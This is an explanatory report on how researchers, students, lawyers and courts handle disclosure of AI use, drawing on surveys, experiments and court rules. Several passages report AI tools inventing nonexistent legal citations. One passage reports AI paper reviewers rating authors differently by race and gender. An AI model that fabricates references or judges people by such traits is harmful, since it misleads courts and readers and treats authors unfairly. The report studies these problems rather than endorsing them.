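Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer science researchers to learn what a good disclosure statement should contain. Respondents rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). They rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with the author doing most of the work, and with the AI doing most of it. The average rating was 2.95. Generating synthetic data was rated highest at 4.02, proposing hypotheses scored 3.54, and editing for readability was near the bottom. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and fell by nearly as much when the author did.

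The respondents' mean age was under 27, and about half had less than a year's experience reviewing papers. Their preferences may differ from those of the senior researchers who decide which papers to accept. They also answered an anonymous question about whether they had used AI in a past paper without disclosing it. Their answers would be the most direct evidence on honesty in this field, but the paper does not report them.

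Mohapatra and Pruthi then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort all 13,867 statements by content, and checked a sample of the results against human readers. Authors mostly disclosed tasks that respondents cared little about. Editing appeared in 96.5% of ICLR statements and 81.4% of EMNLP statements. Coding came next, at 16.1% and 23.3%. Only 2.1% and 2.5% mentioned synthetic data, the task respondents most wanted disclosed.

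Mohapatra and Pruthi's method partly explains the last of these gaps. They told the model to ignore AI use that authors described in their methods or experiments, and to collect only separate statements about how they had prepared the paper. But researchers would normally explain in the methods section that a model generated their dataset, so some of the missing disclosures are probably there, in more detail than a closing statement would give.

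The dominance of editing is harder to dismiss. Editing may be the most common use, or the one authors are happiest to admit, but many of these authors were reporting something that ICLR's author guide did not require them to report. The 64% rate consists largely of such statements, so it provides little information about authors who let a model shape the research.

The widest gap between what respondents wanted and what statements included was on responsibility. Among respondents, 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 77% of ICLR statements and 98% of EMNLP statements left this out. The omission matters less than these figures suggest, because both conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers regardless of what they write in the statement. EMNLP's checklist didn't ask authors to accept responsibility, and 91% of the statements there were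 one or two sentences long. Nearly half of ICLR's statements listed tasks that AI had not been used for, which was the detail respondents wanted least.

The same three-paragraph statement appears in 95 ICLR submissions. According to the statement, a language model refined the language but had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and the authors are fully responsible. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspected that the papers shared authors, but the papers had none in common. A detector flagged the statement as AI-written. Chatbots seldom give different users three identical paragraphs, so most of the authors probably copied the statement from a common source.

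A copied statement can still be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of authors used AI only for polishing, and that heavier users were just as likely to paste in this text. Then 76 of the 95 statements would be true and 19 false, and a reader would learn nothing from the statement about whether an author had used AI only for polishing. If heavier users never pasted it in, all 95 would be true. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from the wording, and they can't use it to accuse any single author. The statement also contains every detail that most respondents wanted, so it would score highly on a checklist of contents.

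### Why so many authors disclosed

A direct question probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because BMJ Group also asked one and got a far lower disclosure rate. Timing may account for some of that gap, since BMJ's authors submitted in 2024, about a year earlier, when fewer people used AI and the norms were newer.

Computer scientists may also be less ashamed of using AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite survey evidence that researchers in quantitative and experimental fields are more open to using it and disclosing it, so D may be small.

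Fear of desk rejection may also have led authors to disclose. ICLR made the stronger threat and has the higher disclosure rate, as we would expect if fear mattered. But ICLR also had a broader rule, and its rate counted denials and included papers that reviewers later rejected. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. The content of the statements doesn't show whether fear mattered, because an anxious author would admit to polishing and deny everything else, as would a relaxed author who had used AI only for polishing.

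The counts therefore show that asking about AI use does not guarantee a high disclosure rate, but they do not show whether authors disclosed because they were at ease with AI or because they feared rejection. A better test would compare ICLR with a similar conference that has no disclosure rule. ICML, another large machine learning conference, had none in 2026 by Mohapatra and Pruthi's count. If its authors disclosed nearly as often, habit would be a better explanation than fear of rejection.

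Authors knew little about enforcement when they submitted in September 2025. ICLR (2025) announced only in November that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. The organisers would use detectors only to pick out papers for a closer look, and would act only on "concrete evidence" such as false claims or invented references, which are signs of bad work.

In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports 779 desk rejections for all procedural and content violations, but gives no separate figure for missing disclosures. It describes its enforcement as mostly flagging AI-written reviews and finding references to publications that do not exist. Software extracted the references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged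 paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let its authors appeal.

ICLR also required reviewers to disclose AI use, but it did not want to punish those who had made sound judgements themselves and used a model for the wording. It ran two detectors over more than 75,000 reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs then considered a flag as one sign of a poor review.

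The ACL conferences have since moved in the same direction. For its 2027 meeting, EACL, the society's European conference, has software check every bibliography. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected and its authors barred from that meeting and the 2028 one. In the cost model, the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (S) are both high for an invented reference. For a missing disclosure statement, S is high under the rules, but p is close to zero unless the paper has some other fault.

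Disclosing AI use can still protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that if a detector wrongly flags a paper, its authors can cite their earlier disclosure. This gives light users a reason to disclose even if nobody is checking. Heavy users have much less reason to, because an honest statement would confirm the suspicion.

### Sorting tasks by how much they matter

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose replacing blanket rules with three tiers. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that respondents rated 3.5 or higher, recommended from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional below that. Only three tasks reach the top tier: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Disclosure would be optional for editing. Hosseini, Gordijn, Kaebnick and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of help with writing in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*.

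Tiers would reduce over-disclosure and make clear to authors which omissions count as violations. But a second survey could easily put some uses in a different tier. Proposing hypotheses exceeded the cut-off by only 0.04 points, in a survey of 109 people who disagreed widely. The tiers also sort uses by task alone, although respondents cared a good deal about how much of the work the author had done. And they require disclosure of the uses that outsiders are least able to check, because a detector can sometimes recognise AI prose but not a hypothesis that a chatbot suggested.

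ICLR adopted a version of this scheme for its 2027 conference. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires an AI section in every paper and lists which uses of AI must be disclosed and which should be. The required list is much longer than Mohapatra and Pruthi's and includes designing experiments, translating, cleaning data, interpreting results and helping with mathematical proofs. Disclosure is only recommended when AI drafts parts of the paper, although most journals with a disclosure rule would require it.

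ICLR's example statement matches Mohapatra and Pruthi's template almost word for word. Authors fill in which of the required tasks they used AI for, which they did not, and which don't apply, then describe how they checked the results and accept responsibility. The wording of the responsibility sentence is fixed, so nearly every paper may soon include it without any author behaving differently. The list of tasks is more useful because authors who hide a use must now deny it in writing. A determined liar will still do that, but authors can no longer claim they misunderstood the rule. Since every paper that follows the rules will have a statement, the disclosure rate will no longer be a meaningful measure of honesty.

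### Asking better questions with a form

Vague statements may also come from authors who don't know what to write. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, built a web form to help such authors. The researchers first examined publishers' policies and 100 recent papers from selective journals and other venues. Two of the papers had an AI statement, and one of those two statements was that no AI had been used. The researchers then ran design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written such a statement.

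One participant in those sessions said that declaring help with language "would never cross my mind", then remembered using AI to come up with paper titles. Honest authors can forget what they used AI for. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had worked with an AI often misremembered a week later which ideas had been their own. A form that lists possible uses should help authors remember some of theirs.

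The DAISY form lists six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and language editing. For each, authors rate the AI's help as none, low, medium or high, and can add a note on what it did. Other fields cover the tools, the data that authors gave them, and how a person reviewed the output. The form turns the answers into a statement that authors can edit.

To test it, the researchers recruited 31 academics through LinkedIn and campus flyers. Each chose a paper they had helped to write, and wrote one disclosure statement for it without the form and one with it. The statements made with DAISY were on average 127 characters longer, about the length of a short sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Participants preferred the version they could edit. They were no less comfortable with the fuller statements, although the researchers had expected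 them to worry about how readers would judge the AI use.

These results concern how complete the statements were, and the researchers had no record of how each participant had actually used AI. Some of the improvement was also to be expected, because a form that asks about human review will produce more statements that mention it. The participants had nothing at stake, since they were practising on papers they had chosen themselves and no editor was going to make a decision. Their comfort in that setting is weak evidence of how they would feel when submitting a paper. DAISY seems good at helping people who forget to mention things or word them vaguely, but the test gives no reason to think it would persuade someone who wants to hide their AI use.

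Some of the academics in the design sessions wanted to log AI use as it happens, then draft the statement from the log. Editors could then check the statement against the log, whereas neither conference's rules provide anything to check it against. Other participants worried that logging would turn reflection into monitoring, and one wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space". Authors could also hide AI use by working in a tool that keeps no log.

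## Experiments on how people treat those who disclose AI use

Authors who hesitate to disclose AI use honestly are guessing how readers will react. If readers think less of work because its author admitted using AI, a disclosure rule puts honest authors at a disadvantage to those who stay silent. Many researchers have tried to measure this disclosure penalty, the D in the cost model. Their results range from a large loss of trust to a small gain, partly because the experiments differ in what readers assume about someone who says nothing.

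### Admitting AI use and being caught

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

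Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler statements, such as that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still declined. This is discouraging for journals, because most of the declarations they receive are of this kind. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when its author draws attention to the AI.

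Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, and the researchers conclude that disclosing it may be the better policy. That follows only if undisclosed use is fairly likely to be exposed, which seems to be rare for journal authors.

Reimann expects people to be little more forgiving when disclosure is compulsory, and advises organisations to prepare employees for "the trust implications either way". A mandate might even increase the loss of trust. Schilke describes a trade-off in which people gain some trust by being open but lose more because of what they reveal. Someone who discloses only because a rule requires it presumably gets less credit for openness, while the admission is just as damaging.

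*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from a smaller experiment, with 997 participants, which also found that disclosing AI use does less harm than having it discovered. A byline crediting AI at the top of a news story made no significant difference to the story's credibility, but credibility fell when readers learned only later that AI had been involved.

### When readers already suspect AI

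In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found that disclosure could raise trust. They took abstracts of machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and had a small language model produce two more versions of each, one edited from the original and one written from the full paper. All 69 participants had some background in the field. The researchers told about half of them which version they were reading and asked the rest to guess.

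The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance. Many searched for signs of a chatbot, and one blamed AI for the complicated phrases in a human-written abstract. Participants who knew the source focused more on whether the abstract gave evidence for its claims.

On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in the human-written abstracts was 0.38 among readers who guessed the source and 0.78 among those who knew it. For the AI-edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. For the fully AI-generated abstracts, they were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.54, although Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency increased trust in these too. They tested each average against zero instead of comparing the two groups directly, which weakens the evidence for the larger gains.

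Of the participants who knew the source, 55% chose the AI-edited abstract, while those who guessed had no significant preference. Informed participants also rated the edited version clearest, at 1.38 against 0.98 for the human original, but the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosing AI editing seems to have done no harm in this group and may have helped.

The result probably differs from Schilke and Reimann's because Akpinar and colleagues asked the uninformed group to guess whether AI was involved, which gave that group a reason to be suspicious. A disclosure can settle a suspicion that readers already have, but it gives readers who had never thought about AI something new to worry about. The researchers also made the disclosures themselves, so participants had no reason to doubt what they were told. A reader who sees "we used AI only for editing" in a real paper might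 wonder whether that was all.

### How the penalty varies

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, found a much smaller penalty than Schilke and Reimann did. They showed 1,970 people the same news article, written entirely by a human, and for some, added a line saying AI tools had assisted. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether the article carried a disclosure, so the effect on those who noticed the line may have been larger.

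The researchers also varied the author's photo, name and biography to test whether the penalty depended on race or gender. It did not differ significantly by either among human readers, but it did when two language models rated the article. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors higher than Asian authors, and Qwen rated women higher than men. These advantages largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help, so disclosure lowered the favoured authors' ratings more.

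People may judge the author more harshly than the text, which could partly explain why ratings drop only slightly while trust falls by 20%. In a study by Rae, cited by Akpinar and colleagues, readers trusted the text equally whether or not it had an AI label, but thought that creators who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. In similar experiments by Reif and others, cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, people saw employees who used AI help as less competent, less motivated and less hireable than those who got help from a person. An author could therefore have good reason to fear disclosing AI use even if it barely changes what readers think of the paper.

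The penalty also depends on the kind of work. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that disclosing AI use lowered evaluations of creative writing by an average of 6.2% across a series of experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans.

*Unspectacular Feed* summarises a journalism experiment in which detailed disclosures of AI use, human oversight and accountability led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and their subscriptions. Participants had said they preferred the detailed version. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news, though it found that some disclosures did no harm. This is a problem for any rule that requires fuller statements, because the most useful declarations may also do the most harm to those who make them.

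### Reviewers, admissions officers and buyers

Ratings matter to authors mainly when they change a decision. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosing AI use changes ratings enough to do that, using 150 papers submitted to ICLR's 2027 conference. They replaced each paper's AI-use section with different statements in turn, ranging from no AI use to an AI having written the entire paper, and left the rest of the paper unchanged. Six AI systems then reviewed the versions.

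Statements about AI help with writing, coding or research did not significantly change any system's ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings, by between 0.1 and 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. All six marked papers down when the statement said AI had done all the work, one of them by more than four points.

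Even a small drop in score can matter near the acceptance cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026, and added a disclosure of agent use to one accepted paper at a time. The disclosure caused the three stricter reviewing systems to reject 8% to 18% of the papers they had accepted, beyond those they would have rejected on a second review anyway because the systems are inconsistent. Real conferences use several reviewers and a human chair, so the effect on actual decisions is unknown.

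The researchers also read the original statements in 160 submissions. No authors claimed that they hadn't used AI. In 61 papers, the authors reported using AI only for writing and similar tasks, but in 24 they reported that AI had done some of the research largely on its own. A fair number of authors therefore used ICLR's compulsory AI section to admit things that some reviewers may hold against them, which is an encouraging sign of honesty. Other statements were vague. "Assist with writing this paper", for example, could mean fixing the grammar or doing much of the research.

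Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest evidence they cite concerns AI text that reviewers might detect themselves. In one analysis of real peer reviews, human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers containing detected AI text, but strong papers containing it were not rated lower.

University admissions give better evidence about real decisions, although the penalty is again for suspected AI use. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that bans AI. In 2023 and 2024, each essay that a detector flagged as AI-written was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After adjusting for about 400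 characteristics, the researchers estimated a penalty of 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. That figure rises to 6 points after also adjusting for the quality of the essays, which AI had improved.

The admissions office didn't screen essays with a detector, so its readers presumably relied on their own suspicions. In a separate test, staff gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Staff were often wrong, as the detector classified about a third of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human as human or mixed. Suspicious readers therefore also penalize people who disclose nothing, including some who used no AI.

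Buyers may be more forgiving than raters. In an experiment by Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, 654 people started a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. They rated the story lower if it had the AI label, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay as much money, and do as much work, to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. A writer who sells stories directly to readers might therefore lose little by disclosing AI use, while one who enters a prize competition could lose a lot, because the jury decides by rating the stories.

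### What readers assume about unlabelled work

The disclosure penalty compares work that discloses AI use with work that doesn't, so it can grow because disclosed work loses credibility or because work without a disclosure gains some. Research on credibility warnings suggests that the second can happen. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more believable when other items carry one. The effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

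In an experiment summarised in *Unspectacular Feed*, AI labels on images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. People seem to have treated the label as a guide to whether the claim was true, although it indicated only how the image was made.

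Those unlabelled images were human-made, but where authors can hide AI use, readers may also be wrong about who made the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when pictures had no labels, people tended to attribute the ones they liked to human artists, whoever had made them. Someone who conceals AI use in impressive work may therefore also get credit for human skill.

Part of the penalty may arise because disclosed and undisclosed work appear together. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If this applies more widely, the first people to disclose face the largest penalty, and each would be better off if everybody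 else disclosed too.

### Why people stay silent

He and Bu suggest that some authors do not disclose AI use because they fear stricter scrutiny or biased reviews, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). But they did not ask the authors, and when other researchers did ask, fear was not the most common answer.

*Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a survey in which 75 of 110 researchers who had used generative AI had not disclosed it. They could give several reasons, and 60% thought the use was too minor, while 56% thought disclosure was unnecessary. Only 16% were concerned about how others would see it, and 19% didn't know how or where to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* summarises two possible reasons for not disclosing from Yusuf and colleagues'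 2025 survey of 777 researchers: researchers decide for themselves whether their use was appropriate, and AI has become a normal part of their work.

People may prefer to say in a survey that their AI use was trivial than that they were afraid to disclose it, so the true share who were afraid could be higher than 16%. But some researchers object to disclosure on principle. About a third of the participants in Akpinar and colleagues' study belonged to a group that was enthusiastic about AI and tended to disagree that authors should always disclose using it. One of them argued that forced disclosure would let bias for or against AI influence editors' decisions.

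Fear may matter more outside research. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* cites a Harvard Business Review analysis which concluded that employees hide AI use mainly because they fear professional consequences, not because they are unaware that they should disclose it. Managers decide employees' pay and promotion, so admitting AI use could harm an employee much more than disclosing it in a paper harms a researcher.

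A rule can also discourage honesty by demanding too much work. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* considers policies that require authors to submit all their prompts and the AI's replies. Even modest use of AI on a paper can produce hundreds of prompts, which the author would have to find, sort and anonymise. A researcher who isn't ashamed of using AI might still not declare it, to avoid several hours of administration.

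Many students do not declare AI use even when a form requires it. In a study that Chahna Gonsalves of King's Business School in London ran in 2024, 74% of students who used AI did not declare it despite a mandatory form, according to QS Insights Magazine. A Loughborough University blog post describes the 74% simply as a share of students, and if that includes some who used no AI, the share of AI users who did not declare was lower. The post also warns against blaming shame alone, since students may misunderstand the rules, forget them or deliberately hide improper use.

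Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research showing that students overestimate how well teachers can detect AI work. That should make students more willing to declare it, so weak enforcement doesn't fully explain their silence either. They also cite evidence that students who feel guiltier about using AI are less willing to report it. A student who thinks using AI is cheating may see the form as a request to confess, even if the course allows AI.

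From 2023, applicants in Isley and colleagues' study had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, so they could not disclose using it without admitting that they had broken the rules. In 2025, an AI detector flagged at least one essay for 56% of applicants and 69% of international applicants. It had flagged almost none in the three years before ChatGPT was available, so false alarms can't explain much of the 2025 rate, and most applicants that year seem to have signed a false statement.

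### Whether the penalty will fade

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, participants who were familiar with AI and used it often still trusted people less for disclosing its use. A positive view of technology reduced this loss of trust only slightly. Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may shrink as AI becomes more common, but these results give limited support for that.

Research on creative writing is no more hopeful. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the work, found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on how people rated short stories. The later version, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), found a "sticky" penalty that persisted across different kinds of writing and several attempts to reduce it. Additional experiments may explain the change, so it doesn't prove that attitudes hardened, but there is no sign here that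 people became more accepting.

The most encouraging evidence comes from machine learning. Every participant in Akpinar and colleagues' study had used language models, and disclosure did not lower their trust. Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers also ignored ordinary assistance, which nearly every author in that field now reports, and objected only when AI took over the research. Perhaps the penalty for each use of AI disappears as that use becomes routine, but remains for uses that are still unusual. That would help authors who use AI to polish their English, but would do much less to encourage the disclosures readers most want to see.

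Universal disclosure could help even if readers keep marking down papers that disclose AI use. A conference that accepts a fixed share of papers selects them by rank, so if every paper discloses and loses the same half a point, nobody is worse off. Leysen and colleagues point out that this works only if the loss is equal, and their AI reviewers marked some papers down much more than others.

Their other, simpler suggestion is that the conference can require the statement but not show it to the reviewer. A promise not to penalise disclosure, such as a Canadian court's undertaking to draw no adverse inference from a declaration, works only if readers can ignore what they have just read. Authors don't have to rely on that if the reviewer never sees the statement. The conference would still have a record to consult if someone later questioned the work, and it could publish the statement after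 deciding whether to accept the paper.

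## Courts: declarations of AI use and certificates of checking

The Federal Court of Canada, a national trial court that hears mostly immigration cases, promised to draw no adverse inference from a declaration of AI use. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, issued its first notice on AI in December 2023. The revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), dates from May 2024 and contains the promise.

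If AI generated any content in a document written for a case, whoever files it must declare this in the first paragraph. The court's sample declaration is a single sentence identifying paragraphs 20 to 30 as containing AI-generated content. This is more useful than most statements journals receive, because an opponent knows exactly which paragraphs to check.

The duty applies when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". Lawyers need not declare AI use if it only criticised their draft or suggested changes that they then made by hand. Justice Alan Diner proposed a simpler test in a video the court posted on YouTube (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). Filers should ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases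 on a point must declare it, even after confirming that every case is real. But Diner also exempted legal research software, which increasingly includes generative AI, so two lawyers could ask the same question, check the answers with equal care, and reasonably disagree about whether they owed a declaration.

### Three or four declarations in a year

The court posted the video in November 2024 because it had received only two declarations, one in English and one in French, since the first notice. In National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, Crampton said there were "only three or four" declarations in 2024, out of almost 28,000 filings. Four in 28,000 is 0.014%, about a seventh of the rate He and Bu found in journals.

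The compliance rate depends on how many filings contained AI-generated content, which the court does not know. If it was 1 in 100, then 280 filings needed a declaration and at most four had one, so compliance was at most 1.4%. If it was 1 in 10, compliance was at most 0.14%. Four declarations would mean full compliance only if just one filing in 7,000 contained AI-generated content.

Crampton gave three possible explanations. People might not be using AI to draft their submissions, they might not know about the notice, or they might be deliberately ignoring it.

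His later remarks make the lack of AI use hard to believe. He told Schmitz (2025), in an interview published as *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raises a hand when conference speakers ask who is using AI. A show of hands counts people rather than filings, and some of those lawyers may use AI only for emails or for tasks that the notice exempts. Still, it would have to overstate AI use in filings enormously for four declarations to be the right number.

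Many people who failed to declare their use of AI probably didn't know they had to. Lawyers come to the court from all over Canada, and their law societies may have different guidelines on AI. People who represent themselves are even less likely to have read a notice to the profession. The videos were meant to fix this, but at most two more declarations arrived before the end of the year. Few people may have watched them in time. Diner's video had a little over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it, three days after the court posted it.

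A lawyer who weighs only the drawbacks of declaring AI use would also have reason to stay silent deliberately. The court can promise that its judges will not hold a declaration against anyone, but it cannot promise this for the opponent, who reads the same first paragraph. The declaration is meant to alert the opponent. Crampton told Schmitz that the court wanted the other side to pay more attention to the citations and evidence than it otherwise might. A lawyer who declares AI use therefore invites a hostile reader to go through those paragraphs line by line. The court built this disclosure penalty into the rule, so the judges cannot remove it by promising to be neutral.

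Crampton's list omits lawyers who know the notice but think it doesn't cover what they did. There could be many such lawyers, because some of Diner's distinctions are so fine.

### A $100 order for two invented citations

In June 2025, an associate judge of the court ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 in costs personally after he failed to declare that he had used AI in a factum (a written argument). The factum cited two nonexistent cases, which the judge found AI had invented. It was the court's first personal costs order of this kind.

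Crampton called the order a signal. In October 2025, days before he retired, he warned that the court would not hesitate to raise the amounts or to make lawyers explain why they were not in contempt. He also said that very few lawyers had declared AI use by then, so the order had apparently changed little in its first four months.

The court found out about this lawyer's AI use only because the AI had made a mistake. If both cases had been real, nobody would have had a reason to ask who drafted the factum. In the cost model, p is therefore the chance that the AI makes a mistake and somebody notices it. Lawyers can bring p close to zero by checking their citations, without declaring their AI use. The penalty, S, was also tiny. Even a lawyer who was certain to be caught would have risked only $100 and some embarrassment, whereas an American patent applicant who breaches the duty of candour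 can lose the patent.

The declaration rule added little to the case against him, because courts punish lawyers for citing cases that don't exist whether or not the lawyers had to declare AI use. Diner's video mentions *Zhang v. Chen*, a 2024 parenting dispute in British Columbia in which a lawyer had to pay costs personally after citing two cases that AI had invented.

### American judges and their certificates

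American judges began issuing orders about AI in 2023, after two New York personal injury lawyers filed a ChatGPT-generated brief with invented citations. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes orders ranging from reminders of existing duties to outright bans.

Some US court requirements resemble the Canadian rule. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by an English advisory body, quotes two. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. In Pennsylvania, an order by Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires filers who used AI to name the tool, explain how they used it, identify exactly which portions it generated, and certify that they have verified every citation.

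A Colorado federal judge's order, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025), requires every filing to certify whether its drafters used generative AI, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign. Those who used it must also certify that a person reviewed the AI's language for accuracy and that the cited cases are real. A lawyer who wants to hide AI use must therefore sign a false statement, which is a much bigger step than leaving out a sentence. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, the judges of the Western District of North Carolina required every brief to come with a certificate that AI had not helped to prepare it. A lawyer who has used AI on a brief cannot honestly sign that certificate. The master's applicants who had to state that they had used no AI were in the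 same position, and most of them in 2025 appear to have signed falsely.

Other judges care mainly about whether a person has checked the work, and Yeary (2026) lists several of their orders. A judge in Erie County, New York, requires certification that a human being has verified and reviewed the filing. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires parties to certify that they have checked the accuracy of anything AI generated, including all citations.

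Critics usually object that these certificates repeat what the law already requires. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents, and a Texas judge quoted by Law360 reminded lawyers that this holds whether or not they used AI to draft it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided in 2024 not to adopt the rule. Several law scholars told Law360 they agreed with the decision and hoped it would influence other courts. Judge Fuentes withdrew his own order on AI because he had come to find it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

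The objection is correct about the duty but doesn't fully address enforcement. A specific rule can reach people who have never read Rule 11 and set a specific penalty. Some courts concluded in 2026 that they needed such a rule.

### Verification rules in Connecticut, New York and the Tenth Circuit

Under a rule Connecticut's state courts adopted in June 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing must independently verify all the citations, legal authorities and evidence it produced. Filers don't write a declaration, because signing the document now certifies that they have complied. *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, published by Mealey's, reports that the penalties include a nonsuit or a default judgment, either of which can end the case. The court and its clerks have no duty to check filings for compliance, so only opponents, or a judge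 who looks up a citation, are likely to do so.

The rule's coverage of editing matters. In February 2026, lawyers who had to explain errors in two briefs to the Connecticut Supreme Court said they had asked ChatGPT only to help with duplicate passages, word limits and formatting. It altered their legal arguments and they didn't notice, as Read (2026) reported in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings*. The lawyers had an obvious interest in describing their use as minor. But if their account is true, the errors came from the kind of help that many journals exempt from disclosure, and a rule that covered only AI drafting might have missed it too.

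One part of the Connecticut rule will almost certainly produce untrue statements. *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026) quotes a clause under which everyone who files a document represents that they have reviewed the rule. People handling their own divorce make that representation by filing, even if they have never heard of the rule, so it is no evidence that they have read it. The clause's purpose is legal. It makes it harder for someone who files an invented citation to plead that they didn't know they had to check.

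New York's statewide rule, Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026, separates checking from disclosure most clearly. According to a summary on LexBlog, it lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify independently that their filings contain no fabricated cases, statutes or citations.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, followed in November 2026. In *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, Henderson (2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, deciding or dismissing the appeal, imposing fines, or making the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

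Henderson describes the certificate as a requirement for filings that use AI. If only those filings carry it, signing it also reveals AI use, so a lawyer who wants to avoid the disclosure penalty has a reason to leave it out. If every filing carries it, a careful AI user can sign truthfully without revealing that use. New York avoids the problem by not asking for a statement, and Connecticut avoids it by attaching the certification to a signature that every filing already needs.

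These penalties are far larger than $100, but many of them fall on the client. When a court treats an issue as waived or enters a default judgment, the loser is often a client who never saw the brief. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* also lists waiver of an issue among its sanctions, and there the client may be in prison. Judges may hesitate to use such powers against a party whose lawyer was careless, which would lower the S that lawyers expect. Fines, fee orders and contempt are better penalties when a lawyer is at fault, because they can fall on the lawyer.

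### How a certificate changes the incentives

Careful lawyers who use AI have little to gain from declaring it, because doing so exposes them to extra scrutiny. A careless colleague who says nothing avoids that scrutiny until a citation turns out to be false. A certificate of checking that everybody signs gives the advantage to the careful lawyer instead. Careful lawyers can sign honestly without doing anything beyond the checking, while careless ones have signed a statement that an opponent can disprove in minutes.

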